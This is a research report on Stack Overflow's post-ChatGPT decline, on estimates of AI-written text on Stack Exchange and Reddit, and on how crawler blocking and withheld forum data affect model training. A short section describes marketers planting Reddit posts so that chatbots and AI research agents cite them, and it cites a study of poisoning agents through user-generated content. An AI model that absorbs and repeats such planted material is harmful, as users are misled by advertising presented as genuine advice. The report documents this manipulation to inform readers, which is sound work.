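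Published figures for the same month often differ. For July 2026, PPC Land reported 1,442 questions, *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* has 1,346, Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026) has 1,304, and KIberblick's query in late October found 1,175. The Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions, and people keep deleting July's questions long after the month ends, so later counts are usually lower.

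The counts for older months have shrunk too. *ChatGPT vs LLaMA* (Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh, 2024) used an earlier copy of the data and counted 674,425 questions from July to November 2022, an average of about 135,000 a month. The 2026 query returned only 109,120 for November. November may have been a quiet month, but deletions probably explain part of the gap. Because older months have had longer to lose questions, the table probably understates the fall.

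### What was driving people away before ChatGPT?

Huxiu blames the decline in posting on strict moderation, which it dates from 2014, and says nearly half of new users' questions were closed or marked down. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014.

Competition also grew. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, some programmers turned to video, and from about 2020 others joined groups on Discord and Telegram, where asking a question was more relaxed.

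Part of the early decline may have been a sign of success. Once Ana's answer was online, other programmers could find it through a search engine and did not need to ask the question again. A site that answers common questions well should receive fewer of them over time.

Strict moderation and competition from rival sites don't explain why the decline sped up so sharply after November 2022. Moderation would have had to become far harsher at that moment, and most of the rival sites were already popular. But strict moderation may have made people quicker to switch to chatbots. A beginner who expected strangers to close their question had more to gain from a chatbot than someone who expected a friendly answer. Moderation and chatbots therefore worked together, so assigning each a fixed percentage of the blame makes little sense.

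### How much of the fall did ChatGPT cause?

*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect, to separate the effect of ChatGPT's release from the decline already under way and from seasonal dips such as Christmas. Two of the sites were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. The other two were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, and users of both could not officially use ChatGPT.

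The method is called difference-in-differences. Weekly posts (questions and answers) on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Suppose posts on the comparison sites fell by 11% in that time. Without ChatGPT, Stack Overflow might also have lost 11% and had about 53,400 posts a week. The actual 40,000 is 25% below that, so ChatGPT's estimated effect is a 25% drop in posts.

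The researchers did this for every week at once with a regression:

`log(posts) = α + λ + β × Treated + ε`

Here α is a constant for each site, which accounts for differences in size, and λ is a constant for each week, which captures anything that affected all the sites, such as a holiday. Treated is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, and ε is the remaining error. Since the formula uses logarithms, the effect β corresponds to a proportional fall of 1 − e^β.

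*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024) reports a β of −0.163, a fall of 15%, compared with 16% in its 2023 preprint. Both figures are averages over the six months, and they differ slightly because the researchers changed the period and some details of the model. The published summary leads with 25%, the estimated fall by the end of April 2023, when more people were using ChatGPT. The preprint also contains that figure, so the estimate did not rise from 16% to 25% between versions.

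The average is fairly uncertain, with a range of roughly 5% to 24% based on its standard error. For questions alone, the published estimate is a 10% fall, which is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

The method works only if posting on Stack Overflow and the other sites would have followed similar trends without ChatGPT. The researchers checked that the trends were similar before its release, and got similar results when they left out the Russian and Chinese sites. Some people in Russia and China had access to ChatGPT, which would have reduced posting on those sites too and made the effect on Stack Overflow look smaller. The researchers therefore call their 25% estimate a lower bound.

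The estimate could also be off the other way, because the method attributes to ChatGPT everything that changed only on Stack Overflow after November 2022. That includes any contributors lost to wrongful suspensions under the ban on AI-written answers. Those losses would still result from ChatGPT's release, but not from people preferring its answers.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that a separate study by Burtch and colleagues found a fall of about 20% within 15 weeks. That study used synthetic control, a related method that builds a comparison from a weighted mix of other data. The two estimates are close enough to make a large early effect credible.

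These estimates cover only the start of the decline. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues stopped their comparison in May 2023 because ChatGPT's rivals were spreading in Russia and China and the models were getting better at mathematics, which left no group of similar sites unaffected by AI. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow had dropped to about 30,000 by May 2024, but there is no comparable estimate of how much of that later fall AI caused.

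The evidence that AI contributed to the decline in later years is indirect but strong. The share of developers using AI tools in Stack Overflow's surveys rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to the company's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues studied 69 programming languages and found that posts generally fell more for languages with more public code on GitHub, which chatbots had been able to learn from. Dislike of the moderators alone would be less likely to make posts about Python fall more than posts about an obscure language.

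### Did the strike reduce posting?

There appears to be no estimate of how the moderators' strike itself affected posting. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used data that end in May 2023, just before the strike began on 5 June, and Burtch and colleagues studied 15 weeks that ended in March. Weekly posts had already fallen by a third when the moderators stopped work.

Scholtz and colleagues found that users and moderators closed fewer questions during the strike, and that moderators reversed more edits around the time of the OpenAI announcement, probably to undo protests. The researchers say they cannot draw conclusions about causes. The drop in closures might even have temporarily raised the question count, since moderators and users who close fewer questions also tend to delete fewer.

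Weekly posts fell from about 60,000 in May 2022 to 40,000 in May 2023 and 30,000 in May 2024. The strike and the announcements of the Google and OpenAI deals came in the second of those years. Even if their immediate effect was that year's entire fall, which is unlikely because chatbots were also improving, the disputes would account for only about a third of the two-year decline.

The disputes could still have done damage that appeared later. When an experienced contributor leaves, a forum loses years of future answers, and people who get no answer may not ask again. To measure this, researchers could compare Stack Exchange sites where most moderators went on strike with sites where few did. The sites would need to cover subjects that chatbots handle about equally well. Stack Overflow had many strikers, but chatbots also handle programming well, so comparing it with a cookery site would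 not separate the effect of the disputes from the effect of chatbots.

### Why haven't Reddit and Wikipedia collapsed too?

Reddit has not seen a comparable decline since ChatGPT's release, despite the 2023 blackout, according to earlier research cited in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Evidently, a bitter dispute with the company that runs a forum does not always lead most users to stop posting.

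People also go to Reddit for things a chatbot cannot supply, such as other tenants' experiences with a particular landlord, whereas most Stack Overflow users just want their code to work.

However, the number of posts can stay steady while the mix of experts and newcomers writing them changes. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, summarise a study of Reddit that found newcomers posting more in factual forums after ChatGPT's release, possibly with AI's help. It also found that expert users became less active in some forums with many loyal members.

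Kim and colleagues describe another study, which found that Wikipedia page views and edits fell more for articles that closely resembled what ChatGPT would write on the same subject. This helps identify the cause because all the articles are on one site, under the same rules. A dispute between editors and the organisation that runs Wikipedia would not obviously affect the articles that ChatGPT could replace more than others.

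### Who stopped writing?

Researchers disagree about whether beginners or experienced contributors have left Stack Overflow faster. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues grouped posts by how many the author had already written. Relative to similar sites, posts by first-time posters fell 8% after ChatGPT's release, posts by people with one to 100 earlier posts fell by over a fifth, and posts by those with more than 100 fell by about 15%.

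Burtch and colleagues found the opposite. According to the summary in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), the decline was concentrated among newer users with few ties to the community, while experienced contributors stayed active. The choice of comparison sites might explain some of the disagreement. If first-time posters also became rarer on the mathematics and Russian sites, their decline on Stack Overflow would look small by comparison, even if many had left.

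Kim and colleagues studied users who had posted at least ten times in the year before ChatGPT's release. They called those whose posts were at least 80% answers "producers" and those whose posts were at least 80% questions "consumers". Producers made up 2.2% of users, or about 20,000 people, and consumers made up 1.2%. The researchers followed both groups for a year after the release.

The producers gave fewer answers. They asked about as many questions as before, but more of those questions were about new and fast-growing topics. Consumers asked fewer questions but gave more answers, and their answers came to resemble ChatGPT's, which suggests that some consumers had used it. Askers accepted a smaller share of consumers' answers than before and a larger share of producers' answers.

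The number of answers from producers would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. The researchers chose these people because they had been active in the year before ChatGPT, and people chosen for an unusually active year tend to do less in the next one. Changing the thresholds made little difference to the results but doesn't remove this problem. A comparison with people who were equally active in 2020 and 2021 would show how many fewer answers such a group normally writes the following year.

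Other research suggests that experts are leaving. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Li and Kim that found large falls in the number and quality of answers, particularly among heavy users, who may have lost motivation or a sense of belonging. Amir (2026) reports in *'Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival'* on research that found experts leaving online communities. Huxiu says that Stack Overflow's high-reputation contributors are leaving faster because AI-written posts make it harder to get recognition for real expertise.

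The claim that quality has collapsed has weaker support than the claim that experts are leaving. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in the votes that new posts received in the first six months after ChatGPT's release. Kim and colleagues found that producers' answers were more likely to be accepted after the release. The experts who remained were still writing good answers in 2023, but there were fewer of those answers.

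Fewer questions also give experts less reason to stay. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced and expert users cut back more on answers than on questions, and suggest that answering brings less recognition when fewer people visit. Da Silva and colleagues counted 14% fewer questions and 22% fewer answers in the five months after ChatGPT's release than in the five months before. The share of questions without an answer rose from 37% to 43%. These are simple before-and-after counts, but they fit the idea that people who ask and people who answer discourage each other by leaving.

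### Which questions have disappeared?

Han and colleagues studied more than two million Stack Overflow questions from 2020 to 2025. To measure difficulty, they sampled 30 Python questions a day and had an AI model label each as basic, intermediate or advanced. Before ChatGPT, about a third were basic and 15% advanced. Three years after its release, only 6.7% were basic and 53.8% advanced.

The labels depend on an AI model's judgement, so the researchers also measured the code in the questions. They counted the different routes through the code, a number that rises with every "if" and every loop. The count was stable in the year before ChatGPT and then rose steadily. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) likewise found that code examples had grown longer and questions harder, and that the change was stronger and more stable for the most popular subjects.

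The basic questions disappeared mainly from subjects that already had many questions on Stack Overflow, where chatbots had plenty of text to learn from. Ana's question about removing duplicates is a typical example. Less common subjects gained share, including the tag for OpenAI's own API, which grew from 0.008% of questions to 0.15%. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis of subjects for 2019 to 2022 and found no similar shift, so the site was probably not changing in this way before ChatGPT.

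It would be easy to conclude that AI has merely cleared away the simple questions and left the experts to discuss harder ones. But a larger share of a much smaller total can still be a smaller number. As an illustration, the following table applies the Python percentages to all of Stack Overflow's questions:

| Difficulty | Share before ChatGPT | Share three years later | Questions, November 2022 | Questions, December 2025 | Change |
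|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33.5% | 6.7% | 36,600 | 280 | −99% |
| Intermediate | 53.3% | 35.1% | 58,200 | 1,460 | −97% |
| Advanced | 15% | 53.8% | 16,400 | 2,200 | −86% |

These figures are rough because other languages had different mixtures of questions, and the published shares do not add up to exactly 100%, since some are averages and others are for a single week. But the decline hardly depends on these details. Even if all 969 questions in September 2026 had been advanced, that would be 94% fewer advanced questions than in the illustration for November 2022.

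### The company's reply

On 29 October 2026, Stack Overflow's senior vice president of community answered predictions of the site's death in a post called "The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated". In the long extract in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the vice president argues that critics have mistaken "a change in how people access knowledge" for the disappearance of the knowledge and the company, but does not dispute the question counts.

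Stack Overflow had earlier disputed charts of its falling traffic, saying they were inaccurate because it had changed how it measured visits to protect users' privacy. That explanation would not apply to question counts, which come from the company's own public database.

According to the new post, developers report asking more advanced questions. This may well be true of the people who still ask, and Han and colleagues found the same shift. But it is misleading as a description of the whole site, because the number of advanced questions has almost certainly fallen steeply.

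The post also says that developers visit the site to check AI-generated answers. In the survey it relies on, 64% of respondents visited less often for simple questions, while 16% visited more often to check the sources of AI answers. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that the 16% was lower than the year before. Visitors who come to check an answer add nothing to the site unless they vote, comment or correct a mistake.

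The survey probably also overstates how much people use the site. In 2023 the company recruited respondents through Stack Overflow and related sites, so people who had stopped using it were less likely to take part. If it did the same in 2026, the real decline in visits may be larger than the survey shows. Participation in the survey has also fallen, from about 89,000 people in 2023 to just over 30,000 in 2026.

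The company is more convincing when it distinguishes itself from its public forum. It sells software that organises companies' internal knowledge and licenses the forum's posts to AI developers, so the business could survive for years after people stopped posting. Chandrasekar, the chief executive, made a similar point in ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it*, saying that "Stack is far from dead", though many developers were unconvinced.

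The old answers also survive, and AI tools still draw on them. Ana's line of code from 2019 still works. But much programming knowledge goes out of date, and the site now gets only about 32 new questions a day across all the languages and tools that programmers use. The company's latest response is Stack Overflow for Agents, a test version of a service where AI agents share solutions and check one another's. It may produce useful technical information, but it will not replace the posts that people used to write.

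## How much of what is now posted was written by AI?

People post far less on Stack Overflow than they used to, and chatbots write some of what still appears on forums. The best recent estimate for Reddit is that AI wrote about 4% of posts and comments of at least 50 words, and nearly 12% of the posts that start a thread. There appears to be no comparable figure for Stack Exchange, but the vocabulary of its answers changed after ChatGPT's release, mainly on sites where people seldom edit their answers.

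AI developers value forum posts as a record of what people know and have tried. An answer pasted from a chatbot appears with a username, a date and a score like any other post, and nothing marks it as AI-written. A developer who collects it may mistake an earlier model's prediction for a programmer's experience, and training on model output has its own risks.

### How researchers estimate AI text

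Researchers can't see who used a chatbot, so they have to infer it from the writing. They can run a detector on each post and count how many it flags. Some detectors learn from examples of human and AI writing, while others measure how predictable the words are to a language model.

Researchers can also estimate the share of AI text in a whole collection without judging individual posts. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a method in which researchers give a model the instructions that human writers followed, compare its texts with older texts by people, and find the mixture of the two that best fits the new collection.

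A simpler method counts words that models overuse. If one of these words becomes more common than its past trend predicts, a model presumably helped write the texts with the extra uses. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) explains that this gives a lower bound on the share of AI-influenced texts. The bound holds only if people haven't started using these words more in their own writing.

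### How the vocabulary of Stack Exchange changed

Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, counted such words in 3.8 million answers:

1. Liu took answers posted on 170 sites between January 2019 and March 2024 from a data dump and removed the code, links and formatting.
2. Before reading any of them, Liu fixed a list of 56 words that earlier research had found models overuse, such as "crucial", "ensure" and "furthermore".
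3. Liu worked out what share of answers contained each word, averaged the shares, and extended the trend from before ChatGPT's release into 2023 and 2024.
4. Liu made 1,000 control lists by swapping each of the 56 words for a random ordinary word that was about as common.

By the second quarter of 2023, the AI words were about 14% above their trend, and they remained at about that level in March 2024. The control list that rose most was only about 7% above its trend, so the rise in AI words is unlikely to be due to chance changes in vocabulary.

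The 14% is the relative rise in answers containing any of the 56 words, not the share of answers that AI wrote. Before ChatGPT, 5.6% of answers contained at least one of the words, so a 14% rise means roughly eight more answers in every thousand. AI could have written many more than that, because many of its answers would contain none of the words.

Liu tested which of 15 features of a site best predicted the rise. The best predictor, which Liu had not planned to study, was how many answers received an edit within 30 days of posting, measured before ChatGPT's release. The AI words rose about 29% relative to the controls on the least edited third of sites and did not rise on the most edited third. The largest increases came on small technical sites, such as those for the shop software Magento and the cryptocurrency Monero.

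The same pattern appears among answers that nobody edited, which suggests that it wasn't caused by editors removing AI-sounding words. It also depends mostly on how often people revised their own answers, and little on edits by others. People who return to improve their answers may have less use for a chatbot. Users of small product forums may also have found chatbots more useful, or minded them less. Liu had no data on who used a chatbot and could not separate these explanations.

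The study leaves out Stack Overflow, which would have dominated the results, and its data end before the release of the much stronger models people use now. It also can't show whether bans on AI answers worked, because Liu had no record of which sites adopted bans or when. A site where the words did not rise may have enforced a ban well, or its contributors may never have wanted to use ChatGPT.

### Estimates for Reddit

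Several groups have run AI-text detectors on Reddit posts. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) covers posts up to July 2024. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) covers long comments in 51 large forums. The newest figures come from Pangram Labs, a company that sells a detector, and PPC Land reported them in July 2026.

| Source | Period | AI-written share | Detector's errors |
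|---|---|---|---|
| *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* | January 2022 to July 2024 | About 2.5% of posts | Flags 1.70% of human-written Reddit posts |
| La Cava and colleagues | 2022 to 2024 | Up to 8.5% of a forum's long comments in its peak month | Strict threshold; a slightly looser one doubles the estimate |
| Pangram Labs | April to June 2026 | 4.4% of posts and comments; 11.6% of posts that start a thread | Flags 0.01% of human-written text, by the company's own figure |

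La Cava and colleagues found their highest monthly figure in r/teenagers, but that figure is doubtful. Their detector had already flagged comments there before ChatGPT's release, many of them repetitive and unpunctuated. The researchers attributed these comments to older text generators, but some teenagers may write that way. The next highest peak was 7.7%, in a forum about men's fashion.

### How a small error rate misleads

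Even a detector far better than the ones disputed in the 2023 strike can mislead researchers about the total when AI posts are rare.

Suppose AI wrote 100 of 10,000 Reddit posts, or 1%. A detector that catches 95% of AI posts and wrongly flags 1.70% of human posts would flag 95 AI posts and 168 human ones. The raw count would put the AI share at 2.6%, more than twice the true share. If AI had written 4,000 of the posts, the same detector would give 39%, close to the true 40%.

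Researchers can correct the raw count:

`true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)`

In the example, the corrected estimate is (2.63 − 1.70) / (95 − 1.70), or 1.0%. But the correction works only if the researcher knows the detector's error rates for this kind of writing. The detector behind the 2.5% estimate flagged about 1.3% of Reddit posts in the months before ChatGPT, when there was almost no AI text, so the increase since then is only about 1.2 percentage points.

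Detectors also disagree with one another. Of 500 articles that the detector Pangram had classed as AI-written, GPTZero classed 108 as human-written, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025).

### How good is the 2026 figure?

In an independent test by Epoch AI, a research group, Pangram's detector wrongly flagged none of 495 passages that people wrote before 2022 and caught all 297 passages that AI models wrote from a simple prompt. It missed 10% of the passages in which models imitated a particular author's style. GPTZero did about as well. A third detector, Originality.ai, wrongly flagged 4% of the human passages and missed 18% of the imitations.

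Epoch AI found no errors in 495 passages, but the true false-positive rate could still be up to about 0.6%. A rate that high would hardly affect the 11.6% figure for posts that start a thread, but it could account for about a third of the 1.9% of replies that Pangram did not class as human. The test passages were also about 500 words long, far longer than most Reddit replies.

Pangram's sample is less reliable than its detector. The company counted what users of its browser extension who agreed to share their data saw on five websites. In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, calls the results a lower bound because people who install an AI detector are more likely to block accounts that post AI text. That is plausible, but these users may also read different forums from other people.

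The Decoder reported that 13% of Reddit items over 250 words were AI-written, compared with 3% of shorter ones. This matters for training because some developers, such as Dolma's, leave out short comments.

Reddit still seems to contain less AI text than the web as a whole. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for detector errors. This isn't directly comparable with the Reddit figure, because a web page counts even if AI only edited part of it.

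### Could AI posts be hiding a decline on Reddit?

The number of posts on Reddit has not fallen since ChatGPT's release, but AI-written posts could have replaced human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, tested this by comparing advice forums, such as r/legaladvice, with hobby forums, such as r/knitting. They averaged an AI-text detector's scores in each forum for 2021–22 and 2024–25, then compared the changes, which cancels out any detector bias that stayed the same over time.

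By this measure, the AI-written share of posts rose two to three percentage points more in advice forums than in hobby forums. An earlier study reported an 8.3% fall in posts to Reddit advice forums, and Ibrahim and Zaki calculate that hiding a fall of that size would take a difference of about five points. Their margin of error reaches 6.5 points in the most cautious calculation, so a hidden decline is unlikely but possible.

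They found no such rise in comments, but this evidence is weaker. Given one AI comment and one human comment, their main detector identified the AI one only 55% to 66% of the time for three of the four models tested, when guessing would give 50%. A second detector worked better but still performed poorly on two of the models. The method also can't measure Reddit's total share of AI text, because it misses any increase that was the same in both kinds of forum.

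### The work of keeping AI text out

In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026) argues from experience on AskHistorians that moderators are one reason Reddit has less AI text than many other sites. AskHistorians moderators used to judge whether a writer knew the subject, and now they also have to judge whether the writer is a person.

Moderators make mistakes in both directions. Gilbert admits that the team has banned real people as bots and has seen members withdraw after false accusations. Readers also accuse one another, and in one case they accused a famous historian. Gilbert says the targets are often people with disabilities or people who learned English as a second language. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports a hint of the same problem. A detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by people who were probably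 autistic, compared with 1.5% of Reddit posts in general. The gap is small, and AI may have written some of the flagged posts.

For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed 15 Reddit moderators in the summer of 2023, all from communities that restricted AI content. The moderators looked for signs of AI use in a post and in its author's behaviour, which took time and often left them unsure. Some used detectors, but none trusted one enough to let it remove posts automatically.

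Few communities had written rules about AI in November 2024. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) found such rules in 1.2% of subreddits that month, more than double the number in July 2023, and in 17% of the largest 1% of subreddits. More of the rules covered images than text, so these figures are a poor guide to how many communities would remove an AI-written answer.

### Posts planted for chatbots to repeat

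Some companies now post on Reddit to influence what chatbots tell people. Reddit is useful for this because chatbots often look up its threads. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports tests of three AI research tools. More than half of the pages each tool retrieved from social media and other user-written sites came from Reddit.

Shanzila Ahmed runs ReachLLM, a marketing firm that creates Reddit content for brands. In The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), Ahmed said ChatGPT had cited some of the firm's posts within a day. Some customers had also started their own subreddits, which made them the moderators. Reddit had removed some of the posts, and Ahmed's response was to keep publishing so that "there's new content that can get cited".

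Reddit said its automated systems caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026. Volunteer moderators made more than 52% of all removals in the second half of 2025. The moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, gave up on checking posts one by one and banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They did so because sellers were using the forum to reach AI search engines, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. The ban also kept members from posting honest questions about these treatments.

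Some planted posts are written by AI, but marketers can also write fake recommendations by hand. A developer who used a detector to remove every AI-written post would still collect advertising that passes for a customer's opinion.

### Are AI answers worse than human ones?

AI-written answers were often wrong when Stack Overflow banned them. Liu cites a 2024 study by Kabir and colleagues, which found that about half of ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions contained incorrect information. Users who compared ChatGPT's answers with accepted human ones still preferred ChatGPT's about a third of the time, usually for their style.

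Those results are for an early chatbot, and models have since become far better at programming. An answer from a current model may well be more reliable than a hurried volunteer's. But AI answers from 2023 are still in the archives unless somebody removed them, and nobody seems to have measured how many are wrong. Liu suggests checking a sample of that year's answers from the least and most edited sites.

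Votes may not help developers remove AI text, whether or not the text is accurate. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of AI and human comments in 102 combinations of forum and month. They found a consistent difference in 26, and in 25 of those the AI comments scored higher. The AI comments were also longer, which may partly explain their higher scores. A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring comments could end up with a larger share of AI text than the forum contains.

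## What do models lose when forum writing is withheld or dries up?

Even if AI developers could filter out every AI-written post, they would still face two shortages, because platform companies and contributors can withhold existing posts and people can stop writing new ones. Experiments with small models suggest that training without restricted web pages does little harm to general knowledge but may reduce some specialist knowledge. The effect of people writing fewer posts is much harder to measure. Models have kept getting better at programming even as posting on Stack Overflow has fallen sharply, partly because AI developers have other sources of training data, but outsiders cannot see most of those sources.

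### How much of the web is off limits?

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues examined 14,000 websites used as sources for C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three widely used training collections. They used the Wayback Machine to track each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site's text as restricted if its robots.txt file blocked at least one crawler from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl or the Internet Archive.

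In mid-2023 about 1% of the text in the three collections was restricted. By April 2024, 5% to 7% was restricted, and 20% to 33% of the text from the largest sites. News sites, forums and social media drove most of the increase. Terms of service restricted far more of the text, 45% to 55%, but most crawlers ignore them.

Later counts measure different things. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues checked FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, against robots.txt files from January 2025 (*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, 2025). Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited websites (*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, 2025). The newest count, AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026), covers the top 10,000.

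| Source | Date | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Text in three collections from sites that block at least one listed crawler | 5–7% |
| Fan and colleagues | January 2025 | Text in FineWeb-Edu from sites that block a listed AI crawler | 8% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Top million sites that block OpenAI's training crawler | 10.6% |
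| AnswerIndex | November 2026 | Top 10,000 sites with a readable robots.txt file that block OpenAI's training crawler | 16.8% |

Popular sites block AI crawlers more often, so the last two rows do not show a rise from 10.6% to 16.8%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that a quarter of the top thousand sites blocked them. The figures also depend on how sites that refuse to show their robots.txt file are counted. AnswerIndex first published 25.2%, then corrected it after deciding that 715 such sites should not count as blocking anyone.

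Growth in these rules may have slowed after an initial surge, according to a study of popular sites cited in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026). But counts of robots.txt files miss sites that block crawlers in other ways. Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). Websites have an economic reason to accept this default. In mid-2025, Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, while OpenAI's fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000.

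Blocking a crawler does not erase the copies it has already made. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20% of the text FineWeb-Edu gathered before 2024 came from sites that had since barred Common Crawl from the same pages. Developers who downloaded the collection still have that text unless they choose to apply the newer blocks to their old copies.

### What happens when developers leave text out?

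Fan and colleagues tested the effect of respecting opt-outs by training one model on the full FineWeb-Edu dataset and another on the same dataset without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full dataset averaged 42.5%, and the one trained without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8%. A third model, whose training data also excluded 1,158 news sites, averaged 42.6%.

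The small lead for the model trained without the opted-out data comes from a single test, WinoGrande, in which a model must work out which of two things a sentence refers to. On the other nine tests, the model trained on the full collection scores slightly higher, at 41.4% compared with 41.1%.

Medical knowledge was an exception. The researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the restricted sites and trained it on another 100 billion. Adding back medical pages from sites that had opted out raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on public health and science questions from 44.5% to 46.9%. With a model trained on only 100 billion tokens in total, the first score fell slightly and the second barely rose. Short training runs may therefore hide losses that would appear in a larger model.

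This experiment is weak evidence about forums because most of the text it removed came from news, science and health sites, and none of the ten general tests involved writing code. The share of documents containing a 50-word passage also found on Stack Exchange did fall, from 0.54% to 0.35%. The researchers inspected the remaining matches and found mainly posts that referred to other websites, not copies of Stack Exchange answers. News stories often survived because other sites had republished them, but an unusual forum answer may not have been republished anywhere.

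#### Training on open licences alone

Kandpal and colleagues went further and used only public-domain and openly licensed text. Their two Comma models have 7 billion parameters each and were trained on one and two trillion tokens. The one-trillion-token model beat models trained with similar amounts of compute, such as the first Llama, on more than half of the tests, and by a wide margin on programming. It did worse on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the likeliest continuation of an everyday situation, and on PIQA, which tests physical common sense.

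The weak results suggest what the openly licensed text lacked. Other research links HellaSwag scores to tutorials, personal blogs, and text about hobbies and sports, all of which were scarce in the collection. Reddit has a lot of writing about hobbies and everyday life, but the collection had none of it. The collection also left out most ordinary websites, so the experiment cannot show how much Reddit alone would have helped.

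It also can't show that models do well without forums, because the collection included Stack Exchange. Kandpal and colleagues also compared the collection with KL3M, which excluded CC BY-SA text and ended up containing almost only government documents. In a smaller experiment with 1.7-billion-parameter models, the model trained on KL3M did worse on every test. Some of that gap may be due to Stack Exchange and Wikipedia, but KL3M also lacked much else.

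Open text may run short for larger models. To reach two trillion training tokens for Comma, the researchers repeated some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat Comma on most tests.

#### Removing Reddit or Stack Exchange

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test in *DataDecide*. They trained models of up to one billion parameters on 25 versions of the training data, including Dolma with and without Reddit. But they were studying how well small experiments predict which data will suit a larger model, and their paper does not give a score for each version. They released the models, so other researchers can compare those trained with and without Reddit.

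There is no equally clean test for Stack Exchange. One version of the data leaves it out, but the description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, shows that this version also leaves out Starcoder, a large collection of program code. If a model trained on this version did worse, nobody could tell which omission caused it.

Random variation between training runs also makes small losses hard to detect. Magnusson and colleagues trained each of their largest models three times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. On most tests, the standard deviation of some versions' scores was as high as two percentage points. With that much variation, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If removing Reddit really lowered a model's score on a test by one point, the experiment could easily fail to detect it.

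Small models can also be too weak for a test to detect what they have lost. Both of the main models that Fan and colleagues trained scored 32.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects, where guessing gives 25%. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) varied the share of training data taken from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content, from zero to a quarter. MMLU scores hardly changed, from 31.2% with no 4chan posts to 32.8% when they made up a fifth of the data. These scores don't show that a model behaves the same with and without 4chan, because a general exam does not measure most of what forum text might change.

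### What about posts that nobody wrote?

Suppose a popular Python library changes how it handles dates, and programs that also use a certain database start to lose an hour every spring. In 2015, somebody would probably have asked about it on Stack Overflow, and another user might have answered the next day. In 2026, the programmer asks a chatbot, rejects three wrong suggestions, and finds the cause alone but doesn't post it. That leaves no public answer for other programmers to find or for later models to be trained on.

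No experiment appears to isolate the effect of such missing answers. Researchers could take software changes made after a certain date and compare how well models handle the ones people discussed widely on forums with the ones nobody discussed. They would have to match the changes for the quality of their documentation and the amount of code that uses them, since popular software has more documentation and code as well as more forum discussion.

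There is better evidence that old training text affects models. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that the age of pretraining documents significantly affects a model's performance, and that later training reduces this effect but does not remove it. A model that learned mainly from old posts may therefore not be fully updated by later training on a few recent examples.

Chatbots can partly make up for old training data by looking up answers, but only answers that somebody has published. Websites are more willing to allow lookups than training. AnswerIndex found that 6.7% of sites block OpenAI's search crawler, while 16.8% block its training crawler.

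### Would AI-written text fill the gap?

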